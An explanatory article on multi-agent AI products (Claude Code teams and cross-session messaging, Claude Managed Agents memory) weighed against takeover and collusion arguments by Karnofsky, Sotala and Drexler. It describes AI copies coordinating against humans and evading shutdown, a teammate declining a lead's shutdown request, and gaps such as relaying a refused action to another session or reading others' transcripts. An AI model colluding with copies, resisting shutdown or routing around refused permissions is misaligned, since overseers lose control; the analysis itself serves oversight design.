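# Multi-agent orchestration products and the isolation between AI instances

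## Why copies of one model do not automatically act as one

A large language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a company computes once in training and can then run on as many computers as it can pay for. Multi-agent orchestration products are software that runs several copies of a model, divides a job among them and passes results between them. Anthropic, Databricks and other companies sell these products to customers with long jobs, such as writing software or processing documents, that several copies can work on at once.

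These products bear on the older AI safety question of whether a model's copies would work together towards aims its developers never intended. Some writers assumed they would. Others thought separate systems would find it hard to coordinate, and found this somewhat reassuring. Companies now sell software designed to coordinate copies, so it matters what made coordination hard.

### Instances, context windows and sessions

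An instance is one running copy of a model. It has its own instructions and its own working text, which consists of the messages so far, the documents it has opened, and the output it has produced. The context window is the text an instance can process at one time. A session is one continuous run of an instance. When the session ends, the working text is lost unless a program has saved it.

All instances of a model have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge and habits of reasoning. But the weights hold what the model learned in training, and ordinary use does not change them. Anything an instance finds out while working is held only in its context window. If a company instructs one instance to bargain with a supplier and gives another the confidential budget to check, the bargaining instance cannot see the budget, or any of the other instance's text, unless a person or a program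 copies it across.

An instance may also know very little about its own situation. According to *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a commentary on the document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave, many instances run only briefly, on one subtask, without any knowledge of the larger job. The essay predicts that instances will continue to have separate contexts and no shared memory, at least for the foreseeable future. However, some products already provide a form of shared memory by letting sessions read a common store of notes.

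Orchestration gives instances different roles. An agent is an instance that can take actions, such as running a program or sending an email, as well as write replies. The lead agent divides the work. A subagent is a helper that mainly reports back to the lead agent, while a teammate is a helper that also works directly with other helpers. Sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can form teams of this kind. A channel is any way for one instance to pass information to another. The vendor may provide it, or the instances may improvise it. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI agents built message boards even though the company had meant to isolate them. Shared memory means stored notes or files that more than one instance or session can read. Isolation is a limit on what an instance can read, whom it can contact or what it can act on. Collusion here means cooperation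 among agents towards something their developers or operators did not intend.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AI systems about as capable as skilled humans would pose a danger of takeover if there were very many of them and they coordinated. Writers on AI takeover have often imagined a single system far more intelligent than any person instead.

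The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first human-level system, and about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years of running time. The developer could therefore use the computing power that went into training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In Karnofsky's comparison, the copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion, and would outnumber the United States armed forces by more than a hundred to one. Copies that earned money could rent more hardware and run more copies.

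Karnofsky doubts that humans could stop a large population of AIs by switching off the servers. He thinks the AIs would probably find property safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies to rent it. He also thinks it would not help much for many companies and governments to each have their own AI systems, because if those systems are willing to coordinate against humans, their total number and resources are what matter.

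Karnofsky openly starts his essay from the premise that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen next. Much of his argument depends on that premise. He addresses how they would coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Email would give them a channel, but a copy would still have to work out whom to write to and whether to believe the answer.

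Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, earlier gave reasons to think that copies could coordinate easily. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that large groups of people often fail to secure something that would benefit them all, because each member's contribution is negligible and each does better by leaving the effort to the rest. Sotala argues that this need not apply to digital minds. Designers might build copies without any self-interest, especially if losing one copy did not threaten the overall purpose. Copies with identical goals would not need to guard against defectors or spend resources on enforcement. They would also misunderstand each other less, since misunderstanding arises largely when two people attach different concepts to the same words.

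Sotala cautions that perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills all depend, to differing degrees, on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Current models only partly meet this condition. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can copy them, and the copies share the same concepts. But developers cannot reliably write a chosen goal into the weights, and a technique one instance works out during a session reaches the others only if somebody passes it on.

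### The argument that separate systems would not collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the assumption that advanced AI systems would inevitably collude. Drexler repeated the argument in 2022 and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few actors or the plot can survive some defections, when the actors have similar histories and objectives, when any of them can communicate with any other, when they interact repeatedly and can observe what the others do, and when all of them know that these conditions hold. Under the opposite conditions, collusion becomes fragile. A plot that needs many participants, each with a different role and only part of the information, can fail if one auditor refuses to cooperate.

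Drexler argues that good engineering tends to make collusion between AI systems fragile, even when that isn't the goal. A developer who wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose solutions and others criticise them. The developer will also limit connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies, use fixed models that carry no history from one problem to the next, and give each component only the information its task requires. Humans could then get trustworthy work from a collection of systems without trusting any one of them.

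This claim is about what designers can build. It is no assurance about an arbitrary group of AI systems, especially not a hundred copies of one model that can all message each other and read the same notes. Those copies are similar, communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly in plain view, which are three of the conditions that Drexler lists as helping collusion.

Critics have answered that if twenty systems much cleverer than humans could all gain by cooperating, they would find a way to do so, however humans had tried to keep them apart. As it stands, this objection is too general to settle much, because it leaves out how a system that receives one question, with no record of the previous one, would learn that it had potential partners. The objection is stronger against a pair of systems that argue with each other at length than against a large and varied collection.

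Copies are a harder problem for Drexler's argument, which relies on diversity. The leading developers have mostly trained a few large general models and sold access to many instances of each. A critic with the same weights as the proposer is likely to have the same blind spots, so a designer who wants independent checks has to count any number of copies as a single source. Customers do mix models to some extent. According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on usage data from more than 20,000 organisations that use the company's data software, 78 per cent of companies used two or more model families in October 2025. This does not mean that they used one family to check another's work.

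The two arguments are also in some tension over defectors. A hundred million copies that planned to overpower humans by numbers could lose a million and carry on, but if the plot depended on secrecy beforehand, one copy that reported it might be enough to end it. Identical weights make such a report less likely, though different instructions make it more likely.

### Six conditions for acting together

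"Coordination difficulty" loosely refers to several obstacles, and a product may remove one without removing the others. Instances can act together only if six conditions hold.

1. A channel. An instance that finds a fault in a program can warn another instance only if there is a message service, a common file or some other place where one can leave text and the other can read it.
2. A way to find one another. An instance with an email account still needs an address, and has to tell the addresses of other instances from those of people.
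3. Grounds for trust. An instance that reads "I am another copy of you, so follow my plan" needs a reason to believe it, because an attacker can plant the same words in a web page (a technique known as prompt injection).
4. A common goal. Two instances of one model, one bargaining for the buyer and one for the seller, have identical weights and work towards opposite prices.
5. Memory that outlasts a session. A plan that takes a week collapses if every session lasts an hour and the next one starts with no record of it.
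6. A workable division of labour. Ten instances that set out to repair one program achieve little more than a single instance if all ten start on the same fault.

Ordinary, approved teamwork needs the same six things as collusion. A vendor that supplies them for a customer's project therefore also supplies much of what a collusive group would need, though the project's common goal is the customer's.

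### What copies may share without a channel

Some of these conditions may come with the weights, most likely a common goal. Every copy has whatever dispositions training left in the model, so the copies do not need to communicate to share them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) advises the model to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic offers this exercise to help the model judge requests, including attempts to split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But if a model is disposed to overlook a certain kind of fault when it reviews other instances' work, every reviewing instance may overlook it, even if the instances never communicate.

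Being copies of the same model gives two instances only partial grounds to trust each other. An instance that knows its counterpart has the same weights and similar instructions can predict the counterpart's decision by working out its own. But it first has to learn that the counterpart is a copy, and a true statement saying so looks exactly like a forged one.

There is limited experimental evidence about copies finding one another. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for a choice that stands out, so that people settle on it without conferring. If two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match, choosing at random gives them a 1% chance of winning. People do better by choosing numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

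*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination problems. The main test used two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, across three shuffled orders of the options. The coordination index measured success as the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *m* of the *n* players choose an option, that option contributes *m*(*m* − 1), and the index is the sum of these contributions divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Ten players who split six to four between two options score (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47. The paper then multiplies the index by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however many options there are.

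When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed more than the people had. When told to coordinate, they kept up with the people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on subtle cultural cues. The result most relevant to copies is that groups from a single model family agreed substantially more than mixed groups, because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list, which fails when two instances see the list in different orders. The main results come from open-weight models rather than the strongest commercial ones. Choosing the same item from a short list is also much easier than guessing where on the internet another copy might have left a message.

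Copies of a model share the same weights, but the weights hold no memory of last week's session. Being alike can also make it harder for instances to divide work. Suppose two instances need to split two faulty files between them without communicating. If both follow the rule of taking the first file, they will always choose the same one, while choosing at random splits the work only half the time. To split it reliably, they need different numbers or roles, or a lead agent that assigns the files.

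### Counting the links

Once channels exist, the number of links depends heavily on their layout. In a hub, the lead agent exchanges messages with every other member, and the other members do not write to each other, so a group of *n* members, counting the lead agent, needs *n* − 1 links. With full messaging, every member can write to every other. Each of the *n* members then has *n* − 1 possible partners, and each link joins two members, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. A group of 16 has 15 links in a hub and 120 with full messaging, while a group of 100 has 99 and 4,950. With full messaging, a roughly sixfold increase in members therefore produces about a fortyfold increase in links.

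A hub needs few connections and is fairly easy to watch, since everything sent through the official channels passes through one instance, the lead agent. This puts a heavy load on the lead agent. Ninety-nine reports of 1,000 words each add 99,000 words to its context window before it writes anything. Full messaging relieves the lead agent, but every member may then have to read messages from 99 others, and so may anyone who supervises the group.

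Shared memory greatly reduces the number of connections a group needs. If 100 members can all read and write one folder, 100 connections, one for each member, let any of the 4,950 pairs exchange information. A supervisor has only one place to inspect, but a false or malicious note there can reach everyone.

### What customers pay for

Vendors have a commercial reason to remove the obstacles to collusion, even if nobody wants collusion, because customers pay for agents that work well together. In its predictions for 2026, the consultancy Deloitte says businesses may look for agent protocols that offer messaging, registries through which agents can discover one another, shared context and memory, and built-in negotiation and delegation. Together with authentication, which Deloitte also recommends, these features cover five of the six conditions, and the customer's own task supplies the sixth,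 a common goal. Deloitte estimates that the market for autonomous agents will be worth 8.5 billion dollars in 2026 and 35 billion in 2030, or as much as 45 billion if businesses get better at orchestration. It also cites an estimate that companies could cancel more than 40 per cent of today's agent projects by 2027 because of cost, complexity or risk.

The most striking adoption figure comes from Databricks, whose report states that the use of multi-agent systems grew by 327 per cent in four months. That is a little more than a quadrupling. The figure is genuine, but it needs its context. Databricks launched Supervisor Agent, its product for orchestrating other agents, in July 2025, and the usage data end in October 2025, so the growth is that of a new product from a low base. By October, Supervisor Agent accounted for 37 per cent of all use of Agent Bricks, the company's set of tools for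 building agents. SiliconANGLE (2026), in *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks*, attributed the rise to the rapid introduction of orchestration features, and noted that one vendor's customers do not statistically represent businesses at large. (The same percentage also turns up in an unrelated Salesforce forecast, for growth in the adoption of AI agents by 2027.)

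Other figures suggest real but shallower adoption. Databricks quotes a finding by MIT Technology Review that only 19 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents, mostly to a limited extent. Anthropic, which sells such agents, surveyed more than 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. It found that 57 per cent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and 16 per cent for processes that cross teams or business functions. One instance can do several stages in turn, so the 57 per cent is at best an upper bound on how many of the surveyed organisations used multi-agent systems.

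Customers also pay for isolation, which counters the commercial argument. A bank that hires agents from a software company does not want another bank's agents to read its files, so it will ask for tenant isolation, which separates the data and agents of different customers on the same service. It may also ask for permission boundaries, which are rules that let an instance take certain actions only with approval it cannot give itself. Deloitte recommends access control and secure messaging alongside shared memory and delegation. Databricks reports that use of AI Gateway, its product for governing AI systems, grew sevenfold in nine months, and that companies with governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production. The causation could easily run the other way, since a company with many projects has more reason to buy the tools.

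Customers want both, but mostly in different places. They want isolation around their data and between themselves and strangers. Among the agents working on one project inside that boundary, they want as little friction as possible. Databricks' Neon database service shows how the two fit together. By October 2025, AI agents created 97 per cent of its database branches, which are isolated working versions of a database where an agent can experiment safely. Because this isolation protects the original data without separating the agents from one another, customers can risk running more of them.

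## Claude Code: sessions that form teams and message each other

In Claude Code, a user types a request, usually in a terminal window, and an instance of Claude reads and edits the project's files and runs commands. A programmer may keep several sessions open on one project, but until August 2026 these sessions had no built-in way to contact each other. *Your Claude Code sessions can now reach each other* (Vonk, 2026) gives an example of the problems this could cause. Two sessions were working on different articles in the same directory when one switched the directory to another branch, a separate line of versions of the same files. The other session did not detect the switch and saved its finished fix to a branch nobody was looking at. Vonk lost an afternoon and afterwards gave every session its own working copy of the project.

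Anthropic has since added ways for instances separated in this way to communicate. Claude Code now has subagents, agent teams and cross-session messaging, and the rules for all three change often. Version 2.1.224 came out on 7 August 2026, and by 11 November the product had reached at least version 2.1.309, so any description of it needs a date.

### How a team works

Subagents are the simplest arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of 23 November 2026, each subagent has its own context window, instructions and set of tools. Claude gives it a side task that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results or logs, and gets back a summary. When Anthropic launched agent teams in February 2026, subagents could report only to the agent that started them. By 24 October, subagents that Claude had named could also message each other, so subagents and teammates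 now differ less.

Agent teams are still experimental and are off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how they worked as of 24 October 2026. Suppose a user wants to add a payment page to a website and asks for one teammate to work on the database, one on the page and one on the tests. The user's session becomes the lead agent and stays the lead for as long as it runs. It starts the three teammates and gives each a name and a written brief.

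Each teammate is a full Claude Code session with its own context window. It loads what any new session in that project would load, including the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, but it does not receive the lead's conversation history. If the user told the lead that the old payment records must stay where they are, the database teammate will know this only if the lead put it in the brief or it is written down in the project.

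The lead also draws up a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. If the tests for the payment page depend on the page, no teammate can claim them until the page is complete, when Claude Code releases them automatically. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next. Identical instances that follow the same rule can all try to claim the first task at the same moment. Claude Code prevents this conflict with file locking, which lets only one teammate change the record at a time.

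The lock protects the task list but not the project's files. Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files. Teammates also sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it.

Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer. Claude Code writes each message into the recipient's file, and the recipient gets it without having to check. Another file lists the team's members, and any teammate can read it. An agent can't message the whole team at once, so it has to send each member a separate message. Anthropic recommends three to five teammates for most work. With five teammates and a lead, there are 15 pairs that can message each other.

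When a teammate finishes, Claude Code sends the teammate's final answer to the lead, which combines the results. The lead can then ask the teammate to shut down. The teammate may refuse and explain why, but the user can stop any teammate directly.

Anthropic suggests using a team to debug by debate. Five teammates each investigate a different explanation for a fault and try to disprove the others. Anthropic argues that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, and that an explanation that survives the debate is much more likely to be right. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is less certain, because all the teammates run on the lead's model by default and may overlook the same things. Users can choose different models for different teammates, which should help somewhat.

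### Messages between sessions the user started separately

Cross-session messaging connects sessions that a user has started independently, perhaps for unrelated jobs, whereas one lead starts all the members of an agent team. MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* reported its release for macOS and Linux in August 2026, and a Windows version followed within weeks. Cross-session messaging is on by default, unlike agent teams.

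Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explained on 22 September 2026 that each session registers itself in files on the computer's disk. The ListAgents tool reads those files and shows Claude which other sessions it can reach. The SendMessage tool delivers text to one of them by name, over a local connection that does not pass through Anthropic's servers. If the receiving session is busy, Claude reads the message between actions. If it is idle, the message starts a new turn, so one instance can set another to work while the user is away.

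Claude can message another session when the user asks or on its own initiative, for example after changing something the other session relies on. *Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code* reports that on 25 August 2026, one session on an ordinary working machine could reach 11 others, although nobody had set up a team. Together with the original session, that makes 12 sessions and 66 possible pairs.

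Because messaging depends on shared files, a session in a container cannot message one on the host, the computer that runs the container. A container is an isolated environment with its own file system, so a session inside it registers in files that the host's sessions do not see, and vice versa. Two sessions in the same container can still message each other. The separation is a side effect of where the files are, and it blocks only direct messaging. If the user has given the container access to a folder on the host, as is common, a session on either side could still leave a note there for the other.

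Sessions on different machines can also exchange messages through Anthropic's servers if the user has connected them with the Remote Control feature. At launch, a session could only reply to a message from another machine, but the next version let it start the conversation. A user can require approval for every message that leaves the machine, and this requirement applies even in the mode that skips ordinary permission prompts.

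A message contains only the text that Claude writes, not the sender's files or conversation history. However, Claude Code saves each session's transcript on the user's disk. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic stated that its automatic reviewer blocks writing to these transcripts but not reading them. A session may therefore be able to find out what another has been doing by reading its transcript.

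### What a message can and cannot do

A user can set each session to accept, hold or refuse messages from other sessions. Accepted messages go straight to Claude, held ones wait for the user, and Claude Code drops refused ones. An administrator can switch off both sending and receiving for a whole organisation.

Most users will probably never change this setting, so the default matters more. According to Anthropic, as of 11 November 2026 the default depends on whether each session bypasses permission prompts, that is, runs almost everything without asking. A session that does not bypass them receives messages without the user's approval unless the sender identifies itself as bypassing, so two ordinary sessions can message each other freely. A session that does bypass them holds every message for approval unless the sender identifies itself as bypassing too. This is presumably meant to stop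 an instance with few permissions from using those of an instance with many.

Claude Code also drops identical messages that arrive close together, slows down repeated messages from one sender and queues at most 50 for Claude to read, so that two sessions caught in a loop of replies eventually stop. In the desktop app, a session can send only a certain number of messages to other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. Anthropic raised this limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November 2026.

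The most important rule is that a message from another Claude session never counts as the user's approval. Claude Code tells the receiving instance that such a message came from another session and not from the user. If a session is waiting for permission to delete a folder, another session cannot grant it, even if both are on the same team. A teammate that has been refused an action also may not pass it to another teammate to get around the refusal.

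As of 24 October 2026, a session could have only one team, and teammates could not start other teammates. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026), a description from the launch in February, gives three reasons for the ban on nested teams: endless recursion, runaway costs and loss of human oversight. A teammate can still start subagents, and the leads of two separate teams can write to each other through cross-session messaging.

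### Limits in the software and limits in the instructions

Some of these limits are stronger than others because the program enforces them regardless of how the model behaves. Claude Code does not accept another session's answer to a permission prompt. If a message contains a Claude Code command, the program delivers it as plain text instead of running it. A session also cannot claim a pending task with unfinished dependencies or send a message over the size limit.

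Other limits are instructions to the model. As of 11 November 2026, Anthropic says it instructs Claude never to ask another session to take an action that was refused in its own session, and never to change permission settings or CLAUDE.md at another session's request. A model usually follows such instructions, but the program does not guarantee it.

The ban on passing on refused actions is the clearest case where the difference matters. Anthropic's page on teams says that a teammate cannot do this and that the same rules apply to messages from other sessions. Its page on messaging describes the rule for those sessions as an instruction. Suppose a user refuses to let session A reset a test database, but has earlier given session B standing permission to run the reset script. If A asked B to run it, the program would treat the request as B running a permitted command. The reset would be prevented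 only if A followed its instruction not to ask or B decided not to comply. If B had no such permission, the user would get a second prompt and could refuse again.

Claude Code has another safeguard in auto mode, a permission mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Since early August 2026, the classifier has also reviewed each message Claude sends to another agent and can block it before delivery. It treats another agent's claim that the user has approved something as untrusted. It checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, then the subagent's actions, and finally its report. If the classifier finds a problem with the report, Claude Code still delivers it, but with a security warning at the top.

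The program ensures that the review happens, but a model decides the verdict. As of 24 November 2026, the default classifier was Claude Sonnet 5, which is related to the models it was checking. The classifier's default rules also allow messages between agents in the same multi-agent session, so it works more as a filter for unusual cases than as a barrier between teammates.

When Claude Code sends the classifier an action to review, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read, so that text planted in them cannot manipulate the classifier directly. This omission also makes it harder to determine whether a message to a teammate originated in the user's request or in a malicious web page. A separate check scans incoming material before Claude reads it. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

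Users can set firmer limits themselves. A rule that denies the SendMessage tool blocks messages to other sessions, subagents and teammates. Teammates run inside the lead's terminal by default, and Claude Code gives these teammates the tool even if their role description forbids it. Users can also attach checks to the task list, for instance to stop a teammate from marking a task as completed before the tests pass.

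### Fewer prompts, fewer checks

Permission prompts slow work down. They also become less useful over time, because people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and its *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* announced that the mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By 24 November it was the normal starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data.

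The case for the change rests partly on the finding that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic inserted a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. According to Hyrax, a website that reported the results, 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

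This is good evidence that the classifier catches dangerous commands more often than a tired person does, though it still missed 116 of them. The test covered commands, so it does not measure how well the classifier would recognise a harmful message between agents, which may look innocent on its own.

Teams make the fatigue worse because all the teammates' permission requests appear in the lead's session, where one person has to answer them. As of 24 October 2026, Anthropic advised approving common operations before starting the team. Each such approval also increases what a teammate can do if another agent misleads it. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code removes some of this freedom by suspending very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any shell command. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, including actions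 by teammates.

Plan approval has changed more. A user can have a teammate work out a plan, without permission to edit anything, before it starts on a risky task. In February, Osmani wrote that the lead reviewed such plans and could send them back, and that the user could give it criteria, such as rejecting any plan that changed the structure of the database. By 24 October, Claude Code approved a teammate's plan as soon as it arrived, without review by the lead. The edits and commands that follow still go through the usual permission checks, but these apply to one action at a time and may miss a plan that is wrong as a whole. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary prompts. That figure covers rejections by users, however, and nobody has published how often the lead rejected plans when it still reviewed them.

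Teams can also form without the user requesting or confirming them. When the feature is on, any subagent that Claude starts and names becomes a teammate, with a few exceptions. Claude sometimes chooses to name subagents so that it can message them later. In August 2026, Anthropic removed a cap of 200 subagents per session but kept limits on how many can run at once and how deeply they can be nested.

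Messages between agents are also becoming easier for users to miss. By 22 September 2026, a receiving session displayed only the first line of an incoming message, while earlier versions showed all of it. The user can still open the full message, and Claude reads all of it either way.

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, although this may be because the heaviest users adopted it first. It warns, however, that a team left unattended for too long is more likely to waste effort.

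### Claude Code and the six conditions

Teams score higher than separate sessions on the six conditions for acting together. The team scores are as of 24 October 2026, and the separate-session scores are as of 11 November.

| Condition | Agent team | Separate sessions of one user |
|---|---|---|
| A channel | Yes, mailboxes and a task list | Yes, on by default |
| A way to find one another | Yes, a list of members | Yes, except across a container's wall |
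| Grounds for trust | Partly | Partly |
| A common goal | Yes, the user's task | Only if the user's tasks overlap |
| Memory that outlasts a session | Little | Little |
| A workable division of labour | Yes, tasks with locks and dependencies | Only what they arrange by message |

Claude Code has removed the most difficulty from the first two conditions. An instance no longer has to guess where another copy might look for a message, because a tool lists the other sessions' names. But the list covers only one user's sessions, and another user's sessions on the same computer cannot deliver messages to them. Crosley's machine had a dozen sessions that could reach each other, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument.

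The program now identifies the sender to the receiving instance as another session of the same user, so the instance doesn't have to rely on the message's wording alone. On macOS and Linux this identification is less reliable than it sounds, because the local connection accepts messages without a password from anything that runs under the user's account, apparently including an ordinary script. A genuine session may also pass on an instruction that it picked up from a malicious web page. Crosley describes Anthropic's approach as treating a message as "information, never authority". This limits the damage from a false message, but the receiving instance still has to decide whether to believe it.

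The user sets the common goal, and nothing in Claude Code gives the instances a shared aim of their own. But the task list would work just as well for an unintended aim as for a payment page.

Claude Code meets the memory condition least. It deletes the team's member list when a session ends. The task list stays on disk, and a resumed session can pick it up. Teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal do not come back, though the lead may still try to message them. Whatever they learned is lost unless it reached the lead, the project's files or CLAUDE.md, which every new session in the project normally reads. Anthropic sells more deliberate forms of shared memory in a separate product, Claude Managed Agents.

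## Claude Managed Agents: memory shared between sessions

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for companies that want to build agents into their own products. The customer chooses a model and writes the agent's instructions, and Anthropic runs the sessions, usually on its own servers. In Claude Code, what an instance learns carries over to later sessions mainly through project files such as CLAUDE.md. Managed Agents has a dedicated feature for this, the memory store, which one session can write to and any number of later sessions can read.

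### How a memory store works

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to check invoices. On Monday, a session works out that one supplier prints the tax on a separate page, and it saves a note about this. On Tuesday, a new session with no knowledge of Monday's work finds the note and looks on the right page straight away.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how Claude Managed Agents shared memory between sessions in November 2026. A memory store is a collection of up to 10,000 text documents. It appears as a folder in the session's sandbox, an isolated environment with its own file system, and the agent reads and edits the documents with its ordinary file tools. The agent's instructions include a short description of each store so it can choose where to look.

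The customer chooses which stores a session can use, up to eight, and must attach them when creating the session. By default, the session can read and write to them. If the customer makes a store read-only, the file system rejects writes to it, so this limit does not depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, combined with a writable store for each user.

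Changes to a store reach other running sessions that share it, so two sessions can exchange information through a writable store while both are running. But each session has to open the folder to see the changes.

The service also saves a version of the note after every change and records which session made the change. Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days and may then delete it, though it keeps recent versions of existing notes for longer. To undo a bad edit, the customer copies the old text back into the note. The customer can also erase the text of an old version, for example if it contains a leaked password, without losing the record of who changed what and when. If somebody notices a false note, these tools make it easy to trace and reverse.

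### Who can reach a store

A memory store belongs to a workspace, which is a subdivision of one customer's account. A program that calls Anthropic's service must present an API key, a kind of password. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, each key can reach only the resources of its own workspace. This restriction is the main documented barrier between one customer's memory and another's.

The barriers inside a workspace are weaker. "Limited developers" cannot open memory stores in Anthropic's web console, but Anthropic says this limit does not apply to the API. Since the role also lets them create API keys, they could presumably read the same memories with a short program. Customers who use the service through Amazon's cloud can also control access to memory stores with AWS's own access-control system.

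Many of Anthropic's customers have customers of their own. If a software company serves fifty law firms from one workspace, the workspace boundary doesn't separate the firms from one another. Anthropic recommends separate memory stores for different users, teams or projects, but the company has to create a store for each firm and attach the right one to each session.

Mixing users in one store can cause errors even when none of the information is confidential. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared memory among several users. In one example, a user of a hospital database explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this and applies it to the next user, who means the calendar year and gets a wrong patient count with no warning. Across three datasets, such harmless conventions changed later users' results in 57 to 71 per cent of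 runs. The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors when reused, and tested only the older model GPT-4o, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A filter that removed personal conventions before saving reduced the rate from 57 to 6 per cent for shared Slack conversations. For one of the medical databases, where the saved records included program code, the rate fell only from 71 to 33 per cent.

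Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) explains that the company's own teams use a few large security boundaries and share information with every person and agent inside them. Anthropic found that people and agents both struggled with separate permissions for each document or chat channel. Broad access surely makes the agents more useful, but it also exposes more people and agents to any mistakes in a document.

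### Dreaming

Agents write notes in the middle of other work, so over many sessions a memory store fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process called dreaming to deal with this. Dreaming was still a research preview in November, and customers had to request access.

In the process described in Anthropic's *Dreams*, the customer selects one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, chooses a model, and can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style preferences. The service copies the store. Claude then reads the transcripts, merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated ones and adds any patterns it finds. This takes a few minutes to a few hours and produces a new store, leaving the original unchanged.

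Dreaming can find patterns that no single session could. If forty sessions each lose five minutes to the same faulty tool, each instance may treat the fault as minor and save nothing about it. An instance that reads all forty transcripts can recognise that the fault recurs and write a note to help later sessions. The earlier instances do not have to contact one another or decide that the information is worth sharing.

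Anthropic says that customers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. A dream produces a separate store, so a reviewer reads the new store before attaching it to any sessions. With automatic updating, the customer's software presumably attaches the new store without anyone reading it. A reviewer can also read the dream's transcript, but checking thousands of reorganised notes is a lot of work, and many customers will probably only sample them.

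A rival system, *MindMemOS* (2026), has a process with the same name that makes many small changes to existing memory. It gathers recent notes about the same person or thing, looks for conflicts, and then merges, updates or archives the records through its ordinary interface for writing memory. It also preserves the links between new records and old ones. Anthropic's process instead builds a full replacement, which is harder to check change by change but easier to discard if it turns out badly.

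### Specialists on a shared file system

Managed Agents can also run several agents within one session. If a website fails, for example, the lead agent can have one subagent read the error logs while others check recent software releases and customer complaints. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* states that the agents share one sandbox, file system and set of stored login credentials, but each has its own conversation history. A subagent reports to the lead, but it can therefore also leave a file that any of the others can open.

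The lead agent can send a subagent a follow-up question, and the subagent still has everything from its earlier turns, so the lead doesn't have to explain the job again to a new instance. A session can have up to 25 subagents at a time, and subagents cannot delegate work to further agents.

In the newest configuration as of November 2026, the lead agent can by default create subagents that the customer has not listed and write a program that runs many agents in the background. The customer can switch off both options. Otherwise, the service starts such a run without requesting approval. A customer can instruct the agent to present its plan and wait, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces this instruction.

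### What customers report

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, uses Managed Agents to draft long legal documents. With dreaming, its agents remember ways around problems with particular file types and tools. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose roughly sixfold in Harvey's tests. The rate without dreaming must therefore have been about 17 per cent or less. Harvey's agents may have kept failing on a few technical problems that a short note could solve. If so, other customers would probably see a much smaller gain.

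Netflix uses one agent on the service to examine logs from hundreds of software builds in parallel batches and pick out recurring faults. Other agents there use memory to keep insights that took several exchanges to reach and corrections people made during conversations, so staff do not have to add them to the instructions by hand.

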